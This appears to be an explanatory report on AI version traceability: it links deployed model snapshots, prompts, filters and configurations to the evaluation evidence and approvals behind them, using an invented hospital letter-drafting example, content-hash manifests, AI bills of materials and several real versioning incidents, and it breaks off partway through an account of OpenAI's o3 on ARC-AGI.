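# Linking a deployed AI system's version to the evaluation evidence behind its approval

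## What has to stay linked, and why it comes apart

Before an AI system is deployed, someone usually tests it, and someone approves it based on the results. The approval covers one version, but the system then changes, sometimes within weeks, and often a company other than the one that approved it makes the changes. The approval stays meaningful only while four things are linked: the version that was tested, the record of what the testers found, the record of who approved it and on what terms, and the system running now. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how, when the link fails, an organisation often cannot establish after an error or harm which version was live at the time or who had approved it.

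### The parts of a deployed system

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, usually with its own identifier. An *alias* is a stable name that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses, so a customer who uses the same alias in March and September may get two different models.

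Many organisations use a *hosted model*, whose weights they never hold. The provider runs the model on its own computers, and the customer's software exchanges text with it through an application programming interface (API).

The model's reply depends on more than its weights. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator places before every request, such as "write in plain English and never recommend a dose". Filters screen inputs and outputs. The *configuration* consists of the system prompt, tools, retrieval data (documents that the system looks up as it answers), filters, routing, numerical precision and serving software. It can change while the model's name stays the same. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude users, *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic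 (the step that picks each next word) can change, and these updates occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly.

An *evaluation record* describes what the testers tested, how they tested it, and what they found. The best-known public kind is the *system card*, a report a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, risks and test results. An *approval record* describes who allowed which version into use, for what purpose, on what evidence and under what conditions. Both records have to identify the version, which they can do with a name or a *content hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do.

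In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes made after release by where they occur. Some alter the model itself, for instance through further training. Others alter the system around it, such as the prompt, a filter or the routing. Still others alter the surface through which users access the model, as when a chatbot and an API offer different versions of the "same" model. A *silent update* is a change in any of these places that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not disclose against a named version and date.

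### Who approves, and what they can see

A developer approves its own model before release. Its staff can inspect the weights, training data, filters and every internal test, so they can know exactly which version they examined. They know much less about how a customer's customer will use it.

Regulators and outside assessors approve a system against a set of rules, and their access to the system varies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the typical arrangement. A company's internal teams have "white-box" access to the internals of the model and its training. Trusted third-party auditors have "grey-box" access, which lets them read documentation and run tests under controlled conditions. Regulators fall between the two and may also review logs. Independent researchers and ordinary users have "black-box" access, which lets them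 send inputs and read outputs.

The remaining approver is an organisation that adopts someone else's model, such as a bank, a school or a hospital. Vadlamani and colleagues don't give it a separate row, but its technical access is similar to that of the outsiders. It can try the system, but otherwise knows only what the supplier volunteers or has agreed by contract to disclose. This limited access does not reduce its responsibility. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for governing AI tools in cardiology, leaves local authorisation with the hospital no matter how much documentation the vendor supplies, and recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the deployed version.

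All three can approve the same product, but one party's approval does not replace another's. For example, a developer that approves a snapshot for release has not decided whether that snapshot should write to patients' doctors.

### An invented example: the hospital's letters

The following case and its figures are invented. A hospital buys an assistant from a vendor to draft the letters that its specialists send to a patient's family doctor after a clinic visit. The vendor wrote the application and the system prompt but has no model of its own. Its software sends the notes from each visit to a hosted model run by a third company, the model provider, and requests that model by its alias.

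In March the hospital tries the assistant on 200 past visits. Two doctors check every draft against the notes for faults that *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes in AI-drafted clinical notes: missing negatives (such as failing to record that the patient had no chest pain), details the record doesn't support, and events in the wrong order. They find a serious error in six letters, or 3%. A committee approves the assistant for adult outpatient clinics, on condition that a doctor reads and signs every letter.

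By September the position is different.

| Month | What changed | Who changed it | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | The alias points to a new snapshot | Model provider | The vendor's software, the system prompt, the product's name |
| July | A new line in the system prompt asks for shorter letters | Vendor | The model, the product's name |
| August | A new filter replaces the one that screened drafts in March | Model provider | The weights, the system prompt |
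| September | The snapshot tested in March receives a shutdown date, the following March | Model provider | Everything now running |

After June, the model behind the 3% figure no longer writes the letters. What the approval still covers depends on how the committee worded it. If it approved "the letter assistant", the approval still formally applies, but the hospital has no test results for the model that now writes the letters. If it approved a named snapshot, the hospital has been running an unapproved system all summer. The new model may well be better, but nobody at the hospital knows. This is a practical concern, because *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports different scores for 2024 releases of Claude 3.5 that share a model name. Moving aliases are not unusual either. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a running list of changes to its API, shows that the company updated the model behind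 the alias chat-latest four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use.

The July edit would matter even if the model had never changed, because an instruction to be brief could directly affect omissions, one of the faults the doctors counted. Some of the March findings may still apply, perhaps including how often the assistant muddles dates, but someone has to explain why they would, and the omissions need to be counted again.

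The hospital is least likely to hear about a change to the filter, and may never have known there was one. Medical letters often mention overdoses, injuries and drug names, the kind of thing filters look for, so a stricter filter could block or cut drafts that went through in March. The approval doesn't exclude this change, but only because nobody thought of it. Even a bug fix can make a test result out of date. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, without changing the models' names. The company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Any image test results from those three days no longer reflect how the models behave.

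The shutdown date limits how long the hospital's best remedy is available, though it doesn't affect the letters that go out in September. The vendor has until the following March to request the tested snapshot by its own identifier, or to run the old and new models side by side to see whether the error rate has changed. Notice periods of about this length occur in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down four speech-transcription models.

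The hospital made none of these changes, and nobody behaved improperly. The provider improved its model, the vendor responded to complaints about long letters, and each could call its own change routine. If the letters later go wrong, the hospital will need a dated account of all four. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a safety team investigates delayed follow-up among patients whose doctors used a note-drafting assistant. The team needs to know which version, prompts and settings were active during each visit and what approvals accompanied the wider rollout. In many current deployments, those details are scattered across vendor documents, the configuration of the health-record system, experiment trackers and email.

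### Four kinds of continuity

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) divides the question of what an approval covers into four conditions (artifact, authority, behavioural and evidence). All four must hold before the evidence justifies moving a system from one environment to another, such as from testing into live use. The work is an August 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, who assembled the conditions largely from earlier frameworks. Its study of 30 public software repositories measured only the artifact condition and part of the authority condition. The four conditions are best taken as careful definitions, not yet as an adopted standard.

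**Artifact continuity** holds when the package in use is the exact package that the testers evaluated. Azarang would check this by content hash, not by build number. Suppose that in April the hospital's vendor rebuilds its application from the same source code on a new machine. A few bytes of the file change, so the hash no longer matches. This break in continuity is probably harmless, because the model, prompt and filter are unchanged since March, and the test scores and the committee's approval still apply to them. But the hash would also fail to match if the rebuild had added new code, so someone has to investigate the cause.

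**Behavioural continuity** requires the running system to match the one the testers evaluated in every component: source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. The June alias change breaks this continuity even though the vendor's package remains byte-for-byte identical. The March scores still accurately describe the March system. If the committee approved the assistant together with whatever model the alias might serve, its authorisation also remains valid, at least formally.

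**Evidence continuity** requires that the test results the approver relied on come from that same combination and not from a predecessor. Suppose the hospital tested, approved and runs the right version, and the only error is that an administrator attached the wrong spreadsheet to the approval, one from a February trial under an older prompt. Azarang describes a real failure of this kind, in which an automated release process authorised a release although the identity field was empty in all fourteen of its evidence records. The only remaining identifier named a slot in the running system, and two different releases used the same name for that slot. None of the process's own checks flagged the gap.

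**Authority continuity** requires that the authorisation cover the system in use, apply to the right scope, come from a person entitled to give it, and follow the evidence. If the children's clinic starts using the assistant in May, the approval does not cover that use, even though every technical component still matches, because the committee approved adult clinics only. If a chair signs on 2 March and testing finishes on 9 March, the chair has approved the right system on results that did not yet exist. Azarang found no existing framework that checks this order, and concedes that comparing two dates cannot show whether the approver considered the evidence.

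The conditions are not fully independent. Once somebody cites the March scores in support of the September system, the alias change also breaks evidence continuity, because Azarang counts it as a break when an evaluation is reused after a change it did not cover. The conditions are still worth separating because the repairs differ. A moved alias is fixed by restoring the old snapshot or running new tests, and a misfiled spreadsheet by replacing it with the right one. The children's clinic needs a committee decision, which engineering cannot replace.

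Behavioural continuity also needs a rule about which differences count, because a test installation and a live one always differ, if only in the label that marks one as "test". Azarang therefore divides the configuration in advance into items that must match and items that may differ. A mismatch in the source code, instructions, software libraries, model name or guardrail policy blocks the move into live use, while a difference in the environment label is only noted in the report. Without this division, a checker would either raise an alarm at every release or compare nothing. For the hospital, a mismatch in the prompt, the snapshot or the filter would block the move, provided that the suppliers had told the hospital what each one was.

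*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) also deals with authority, but for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions with tools as well as producing text. It calls for a rule on when an old grant of authority survives a change in the agent or its surroundings, and argues that good performance cannot serve as that rule. A high success rate is evidence of competence, but it does not establish that a new tool stays within the old limits, and the session that produced the good results is often the one that would be given more authority because of them. The paper proposes a fixed ceiling on what the agent may do, which no result obtained along the way can raise. By the same reasoning, if the new snapshot halves the error rate in the letters, the committee has a reason to approve it, but that does not give the vendor permission to send letters unsigned.

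Some systems need much less than this. Azarang accepts that a hash of the source code identifies the whole combination, and that ordinary software checks are enough, when the model is pinned to one snapshot, the prompts sit in the source code, the tools never change and the system looks nothing up as it runs. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* similarly suggests that users host an open-source model themselves and control its system prompt. But the hospital bought a hosted product, so part of what it approved runs on computers it cannot inspect.

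## How a version is identified

An approval can be no more precise than the identifier it uses. The weakest identifier is a product name, such as "the letter assistant", which stays the same through almost any change to the system. An alias is little better. A dated snapshot fixes the model for as long as the provider keeps its promise not to alter it. With a content hash of the weights, anyone who holds the file can check it without relying on that promise. The strongest identifier is the hash of a *manifest*, a list of the system's components with the content hash or version of each.

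### Names that move

A product name covers every version the supplier ships under it. Abraham and Bucknall call a label such as "GPT-5" a family identifier because it refers to a product line. They use "snapshot identifier" only for a label that refers to one unchanging artifact.

An alias can also cover many releases, though it looks more exact because programmers type it into their requests. The best-documented case is deepseek-chat, a name on the API of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases behind that name, from V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Some were minor, such as V3.1-Terminus in September 2025, which mainly fixed stray characters and answers that mixed Chinese with English. Others changed the model a great deal. The June 2024 release, for example, raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 55% to 71%. By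 the end of 2025, a test result for deepseek-chat from May 2024 described a model nine releases old.

Two names can also refer to the same model. From August 2025, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner both pointed to V3.1, the first with its step-by-step "thinking" mode off and the second with it on.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat to V4-Flash and scheduled the name's shutdown for 24 July. The model behind one of the replacement names, deepseek-v4-flash, has also changed, although the version number makes the name look fixed. On 31 July the name switched from a preview to a release with further training. Since 10 September, requests for it have gone to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture. DeepSeek's *Your First API Call* confirms that the API still accepts the old name although the company has retired the model.

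DeepSeek published each of these changes with a version and a date, so none was a silent update. A customer who logged the time of every request could work out afterwards, at least to the day, which release had produced each response. This takes more effort when the provider keeps no central list of what each alias currently points to. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish such a list.

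### Dated snapshots

Anthropic used to put a date in each snapshot's identifier, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and offered the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated snapshot. Starting with the 4.6 generation, it dropped the date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 identifies a fixed snapshot. The two short names have the same form, but only the older one can be reassigned to a different snapshot. An approver therefore can't tell from a name's form whether it is fixed, and has to look up the provider's policy and record it next to the name.

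The same model can also have different identifiers on different platforms. Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud, while Amazon Bedrock adds a prefix and a suffix to Anthropic's identifier. A checker that compared only the text would treat these as three different models.

Azarang calls all such labels *nominal* references. People maintain them by convention, so they can drift from the things they name. A *content-addressed* reference, such as a hash, is computed from the thing itself, so it can't drift in this way. In one system he examined, every hash in the manifest was correct, but the release name beside them had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

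### What a content hash guarantees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, and changing a single bit of the file produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so an accidental match is not a practical concern, and nobody has published a way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

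Researchers can make two different files with the same hash using two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. These functions still catch a corrupted download, but they don't protect against a deliberate swap. Azarang found MD5 still in use in Jenkins and SHA-1 in Buildkite, two tools for building and releasing software, although newer versions of Buildkite add SHA-256.

If the hash of a weights file matches the hash in a test report, the file is byte-for-byte identical to the one tested. A mismatch is less informative, because a change to one weight among billions produces a mismatch just as a completely new model does. A hash also does not identify who made the file, which requires a signature.

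Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, gives each version of a model a 64-character identifier. Abraham and Bucknall describe it as a content hash and the strongest link to a fixed version they found at any provider or host. Customers must specify the version when they call most models, and the record of each request includes the version that processed it. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, authors publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix a bug in its code or update a software library, so the identifier covers more than the weights.

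Replicate's *Official models* describes an important exception for more than 100 popular models, which customers call by name alone and the company keeps on the latest version. The company advertises a "stable API" for them, meaning that the format of inputs and outputs won't change, though the model may.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who keeps the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving a bit-identical model. This slightly overstates what a customer of a hosted service can verify. Replicate gives the customer the hash as text, and unless the files are available to download, the customer cannot recompute it and has to rely on Replicate to report the right one.

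Numerical precision creates another difficulty. Weights are numbers, and a host can save memory and time by storing each one in fewer bits, which is called *quantisation*. A customer guide from Together AI, another company that hosts models, explains the method. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so the host picks a step, say 0.2, and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple. Weights of 0.37 and 0.43 both become 0.4. Together AI says 8-bit storage loses almost no quality for most chat, but advises testing 4-bit versions on the task in question. It sells both, so its claim about 8-bit storage deserves some caution. A low-precision model can also be the original. DeepSeek trained V4 in a 4-bit format from the start, so its weights need no rounding afterwards.

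If a host saves the rounded weights as a new file, the hash no longer matches the developer's. If it rounds them while loading the model, the file's hash still matches, although the weights in use are different. Any record of a version therefore needs a separate entry for precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI was the only one of seven hosts to disclose precision model by model. It served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights at a precision it didn't state. Even Together AI's *Available models* gave the precision of only 13 of its 20 chat models in October 2026.

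### A manifest for the letter assistant

Suppose that the hospital's vendor and the model provider agree to write a manifest together. Each computes a hash of every file it controls. They enter the results in a list with a fixed order and format, because swapping two lines or adding a space would change the final code even though the system was the same. Then they hash the list:

system identifier = H(weights, precision, prompt, tools, index, filter, serving software)

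H is the hash function, and each item in the brackets is the hash of that component, except precision, which is a plain value. The table shows the list in March and after the July edit, as if that edit had been the only change. The codes are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Component | March | After the July edit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4be190c7 | 4be190c7 |
| Precision | FP8 | FP8 |
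| System prompt | a93d17f2 | **06c8e5b1** |
| Tool definitions (finding the family doctor's address) | d27a883e | d27a883e |
| Retrieval index (the hospital's letter templates) | 5f10bc64 | 5f10bc64 |
| Filter | e8b24a09 | e8b24a09 |
| Serving software | 71ccd3f5 | 71ccd3f5 |
| Whole system (hash of the rows above) | c45e206b | **1b9f7ad8** |

The vendor added the line "Keep each letter under 200 words" to the prompt. The weights have the same identifier as before, but the system has a new one. Comparing the old and new lists of component identifiers quickly reveals the cause. The system's identifier alone would show only that something had changed, so the hospital has to keep the list as well.

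Applied to the three changes of the summer, the different identifiers would have performed as follows.

| Identifier in the approval | June: new snapshot | July: new prompt line | August: new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | missed | missed | missed |
| Alias | missed | missed | missed |
| Snapshot identifier | caught | missed | missed |
| Hash of the weights | caught | missed | missed |
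| Hash of the manifest | caught | caught | caught |

This example assumes that the model provider cooperates, which is the hard part. The vendor can already hash the prompt, tool definitions and index, but the provider controls the weights, precision, filter and serving software, and may disclose none of them. In that case, the vendor could enter the snapshot identifier in place of the weights' hash and mark the filter "not disclosed". The resulting code would not reflect the August change, but the committee would at least know, when it signed, which parts it was taking on trust.

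### Fields that must match and fields that may differ

The hospital's test copy reads past visits from a practice database, while the live copy reads from the real record system, so a hash of the entire configuration would never match between them. Staff would learn to dismiss the mismatch warning, and would probably also dismiss it when the prompt was wrong. Azarang divides the configuration into items that must match and items that may differ, which prevents this problem, but the method depends on which items go in each group.

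The source code, instructions, software libraries, model name and guardrail policy must match. Other items that must match include the interfaces between components, the runtime library versions, where the model runs and the customer account.

Any setting meant to vary between environments may differ. The hash of the configuration file may differ too, because the file may hold things like database addresses, which change whenever the system moves. But the file may also contain the model's name, so the checker has to open it and compare the important settings one at a time. Azarang also writes the two lists into the checking tool as constants, which makes it harder for someone in a hurry to reclassify a field after it has failed.

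The vendor can also put a field in the wrong category. If it lists the filter's strictness under "may differ", the August change goes undetected. The retrieval index is harder to classify. Suppose the hospital revises its letter templates every week. If the index must match, the system stops matching its approval after each revision, and if it may differ, anyone with access to the templates can change what the model reads. A reasonable compromise is to require the search settings to match, let the contents vary, and log a hash of the contents each day. The vendor can then compute one hash over the fields that must match, to compare with the approval, and a second over everything, to use in an investigation.

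### What delivery platforms record

Few organisations could get such a hash from the tools they already have. Azarang studied the public documentation of 47 delivery platforms, the services through which developers build, release and run software. Twenty were general build-and-release tools, such as GitHub Actions and Jenkins, and 27 served models or agents, including Amazon Bedrock, the OpenAI and Anthropic platforms, Hugging Face and Replicate. He checked whether each platform recorded a content hash of the released artifact, the approver and time of the release, the artifact's origin, and a content hash of the full configuration. Each of the 188 answers was graded as recorded by default, available as an option, or absent, then graded again without access to the first grades.

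None of the 27 model and agent platforms recorded a content hash of the full configuration by default, though two offered a partial hash as an option. Sixteen recorded a version number by default for all or most of the configuration.

Version numbers are useful labels, but some identify less than they seem to. Google's Vertex AI keeps permanent revisions of an agent, but a revision records the storage addresses of files, so their contents could change without changing the revision. Although a Vercel deployment can't change once it exists, a team's routing rules can switch the model behind it. Anthropic's managed agents have a single version number that usefully covers the model, instructions, tools and skills, but it is a counter and isn't derived from their contents.

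Two platforms came close to identifying a deployed version by hash. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, hashes the weights, template, system prompt and parameters together but omits the serving configuration. Hugging Face identifies each state of a model's repository by hash, but its hosted endpoints follow the newest state unless the customer specifies one. A name alone may not show that the weights have changed. Azarang cites a measurement of the largest public model registry in which about 41% of weight changes appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

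The zero is the survey's most reliable number. A single counterexample would refute it, and Azarang lists the pages he consulted for every "absent" grade. The grades on that question from the two rounds matched for all 20 build tools and for 23 of the 27 other platforms, and the second round found no default. Azarang treats the figure of sixteen as an upper limit because it rests on vendors' descriptions of their own products. Language models did the grading in both rounds and may have made the same mistakes twice. Replicate is in the sample but does not contradict the zero, presumably because its hash covers the packaged model and not the prompts and tools that a customer adds.

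The numbers will also go out of date quickly. OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompt and agent-builder features to shut down on 30 November 2026, leaving customers to version their prompts in their own code repositories. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

### Bills of materials for AI

If platforms start to produce manifests, they will probably use a format that security teams already know, the *software bill of materials*. This is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, usually used to find every product that contains a faulty library. The two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, have both been extending their coverage of AI.

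CycloneDX comes from the security foundation OWASP. Its version 1.7 covers machine learning models and is a formal standard, ECMA-424, according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). Version 2.0 was due in autumn 2026, with formal approval expected in December, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is less settled. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January and warned that features might still change, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final release as of 9 September. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, describes updated sections for AI and datasets and a new one for cloud services, which a list of software packages can't adequately describe. The new section includes the deployment configuration, which is the information buyers of a hosted assistant need most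 and usually don't have.

Governments have begun to specify what the lists should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first recommended minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in May 2026. American, Canadian and other agencies published minimum elements for software in general in July. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) makes clear that these also apply to AI software and to software sold as a service. The hospital could cite both documents when it asks the vendor for a list.

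An AI bill of materials alone won't secure the approval. The G7 document calls it "not sufficient" for cybersecurity without tools such as vulnerability scanners, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports. For the hospital, the greater risk is that the list describes the intended system rather than the running one. Bennet presents a tool that compiles an AI bill of materials from user guides, source code and model pages, and checks these sources for conflicts. This saves a lot of work, but a list compiled from documentation will repeat any errors in the documentation.

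### The same identifier, different answers

A system can also malfunction while its identifier stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces the worse answers Claude had been giving in the previous weeks to three faults in the infrastructure that serves the models.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
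| A misconfiguration made improbable words probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| New word-selection code exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users were affected far more than average. Anthropic did not publish comparable figures for the other two faults.

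The faults also affected platforms differently. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, and the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. At the time, Anthropic's *All models* told developers that snapshots with the same date were "identical across all platforms". That may well have been true of the weights, but customers' experience differed by platform, which supports Azarang's decision to include the model's location among the fields that must match.

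A full manifest would have helped with some of these faults. The misconfiguration and the new word-selection code both changed the serving software, so the system's hash would have changed in late August. But the change would have looked like any other update, and a large provider makes many. The routing fault is harder to detect because two server configurations were running at once under one model name. A customer would need a record of which configuration had handled each request.

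Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and committed to running them continuously on the systems customers use.

The compiler bug also shows how the same files can produce different text. Claude computes a probability for each possible next word in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler had moved some of the steps to 32-bit arithmetic to save time. The steps then gave different results for which word was most probable, and that word sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had patched this symptom in December 2024. When its engineers removed the patch in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they uncovered a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut failed only at certain *batch sizes*, the number of requests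 a chip processes together, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending partly on what else the chip was processing.

The output of a healthy system also varies, for two reasons. First, a model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Customers can usually switch this off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable word. Second, computers round as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips and batch sizes can change the order of the additions inside a model. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and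 everything after that word may differ too.

If the hashes match, the hospital can therefore expect similar error rates, but not identical letters. In March its doctors found serious errors in six of 200 draft letters. If each draft has an independent 3% chance of a serious error, about 19 in 20 repeat trials of the same size on an unchanged system would have between two and eleven drafts with serious errors. Nine such drafts in a repeat trial would be only weak evidence that the system had changed.

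## What an evaluation record must say about the system tested

In March the hospital's doctors found serious errors in six of 200 draft letters. Someone who reads that 3% figure in September needs to know which version of the assistant wrote the letters and under what conditions, including the prompt and the kind of patient. The table shows what the hospital would have to record, assuming the vendor and the model provider share their manifest.

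| Field | The hospital's entry for March | What a reader cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | The alias, and the snapshot it pointed to | Whether the model now running is the one the doctors tested |
| Configuration | Manifest c45e206b, with its list of components | Whether a change in the error rate comes from the model or from the prompt, templates or software around it |
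| Safeguards | Provider's filter on; nobody tried to get around it | Whether the model avoids harmful text by itself or the filter removes it |
| Tools and budget | Address lookup on; one draft per visit; default length limit | Whether users will get the tested quality at the speed and cost they pay for |
| Test-set version | 200 adult outpatient visits, list fixed on 2 March | Whether a later score on "the same test" is comparable |
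| Date | 4 to 9 March | Whether the results existed when the committee signed |
| Evaluator | Two hospital doctors with no tie to the vendor | Whether someone with an interest in the result chose the cases or graded them |
| Number of runs | One draft for each visit | How far the score might move by chance |

If a record doesn't name the snapshot, an alias and a date are often enough to identify it later, as with deepseek-chat. But nobody outside the provider can reconstruct filter settings or a length limit that the record leaves out, and after a year the provider may not be able to either.

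### How much the conditions matter

A model's test score depends partly on its *inference budget*, the amount of computation it may spend on an answer, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The score also depends on the *scaffolding*, or harness, which is the software that runs the model during the test and controls which tools it can use and whether it may try again. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives the example of an invented model that averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with extra scaffolding. The same model reaches 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and only the best of five answers is counted. A reader would overestimate what an ordinary user gets if given only the last figure, and underestimate what a determined user can extract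 if given only the first.

An evaluation record can misstate the token budget used in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave the budget for one test as a million tokens. Six days after publication, the company corrected this to an unlimited budget. A customer who caps each task at a million tokens can't count on reaching the reported score.

Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Figures in three sections had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". The two products have different safeguards, so readers of the first edition would have been wrong about which safeguards were on. Another correction changed Fable 5's best effort setting on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". A customer who followed the first edition would have chosen the wrong setting.

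Test sets have versions too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first labeled its results as OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. Anthropic then changed every mention to OSWorld-Verified, a later edition with repaired tasks. Before that change, a reader might have compared the score with older scores from the original edition.

The number of runs matters most when two scores are close. In its notes on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which uses three trials per task, and 29.0% in Anthropic's own set-up. That gap is smaller than the standard error, so it isn't evidence of a real difference. The notes also identify who produced particular figures. For example, OpenAI reported the figure for its own GPT-6 Astra, and the software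 company Zapier ran one of the evaluations of Opus 5.5.

Because developers correct and extend their system cards, an approver who relies on one should save a copy and record its hash. After publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) added a section on WebArena, which tests how well a model uses websites. Anthropic lists such changes by date at the front of its cards, but a saved copy is the only sure way to know what the approver read.

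### Why developers test unfinished versions

Zapier tested Opus 5.5 during early access, so it may not have had the final version. Developers save snapshots throughout training, often called *checkpoints*, and commonly test several of them. A record would be easiest to read if every result came from the last checkpoint, but thorough tests take time, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules. If testing began only when training ended, the developer would have to delay the release or cut the tests short.

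Outside testers need access before the release if their findings are to affect it, which makes the timing harder still. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company gives external evaluators different iterations of a model, for example one with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. For *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed people who design, write or study evaluations. Three interviewees described a tension between commercial deadlines and the schedule on which testers receive each version.

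Developers also test versions that they never intend to release. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it if a user gets past the refusal. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards, to find the most the model can do. But McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the helpful-only one. They suggest that the extra training that makes a model helpful-only may damage its abilities.

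A result from an unreleased version can support some claims about the released version but not others. If an early checkpoint can explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, the developer should assume that the released model can too, because further training usually adds ability. For the same reason, a failure by an early checkpoint is poor evidence that the released model would fail. A failure by the finished model is much better evidence if its refusals were removed and the test had skilled testers and a generous budget, though the o1 result shows that the testers should run the ordinary version as well.

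A refusal rate describes only the version and safeguards tested, because developers often adjust refusals late in training and a filter may catch what the model lets through. The hospital instead wants to know how often letters will contain serious errors. An unfinished version could make these errors more or less often than the released one, so only a test of the released version would answer the hospital's question.

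### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into ratings. When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. That rating was for what Meta's announcement called "an experimental chat version", listed on the site as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta released the weights of a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

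LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the replies for themselves. It also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it entered in 32nd place with a rating of about 1,270.

On LMArena's scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win this share of the votes between them:

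share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of about 145 points, voters would be expected to prefer the experimental version to the released one in roughly 70% of comparisons.

Both versions had exact names, and Meta had mentioned the difference. People dropped the distinction when they repeated the rating under the name "Llama 4 Maverick". A company that chose the model for its rating and then downloaded the weights would have run a model that no LMArena visitor had yet voted on. The episode doesn't show that the released model was bad at coding or mathematics, which LMArena's overall rating doesn't measure separately.

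### The two versions of o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its most striking results were on ARC-AGI, puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% on its semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again.

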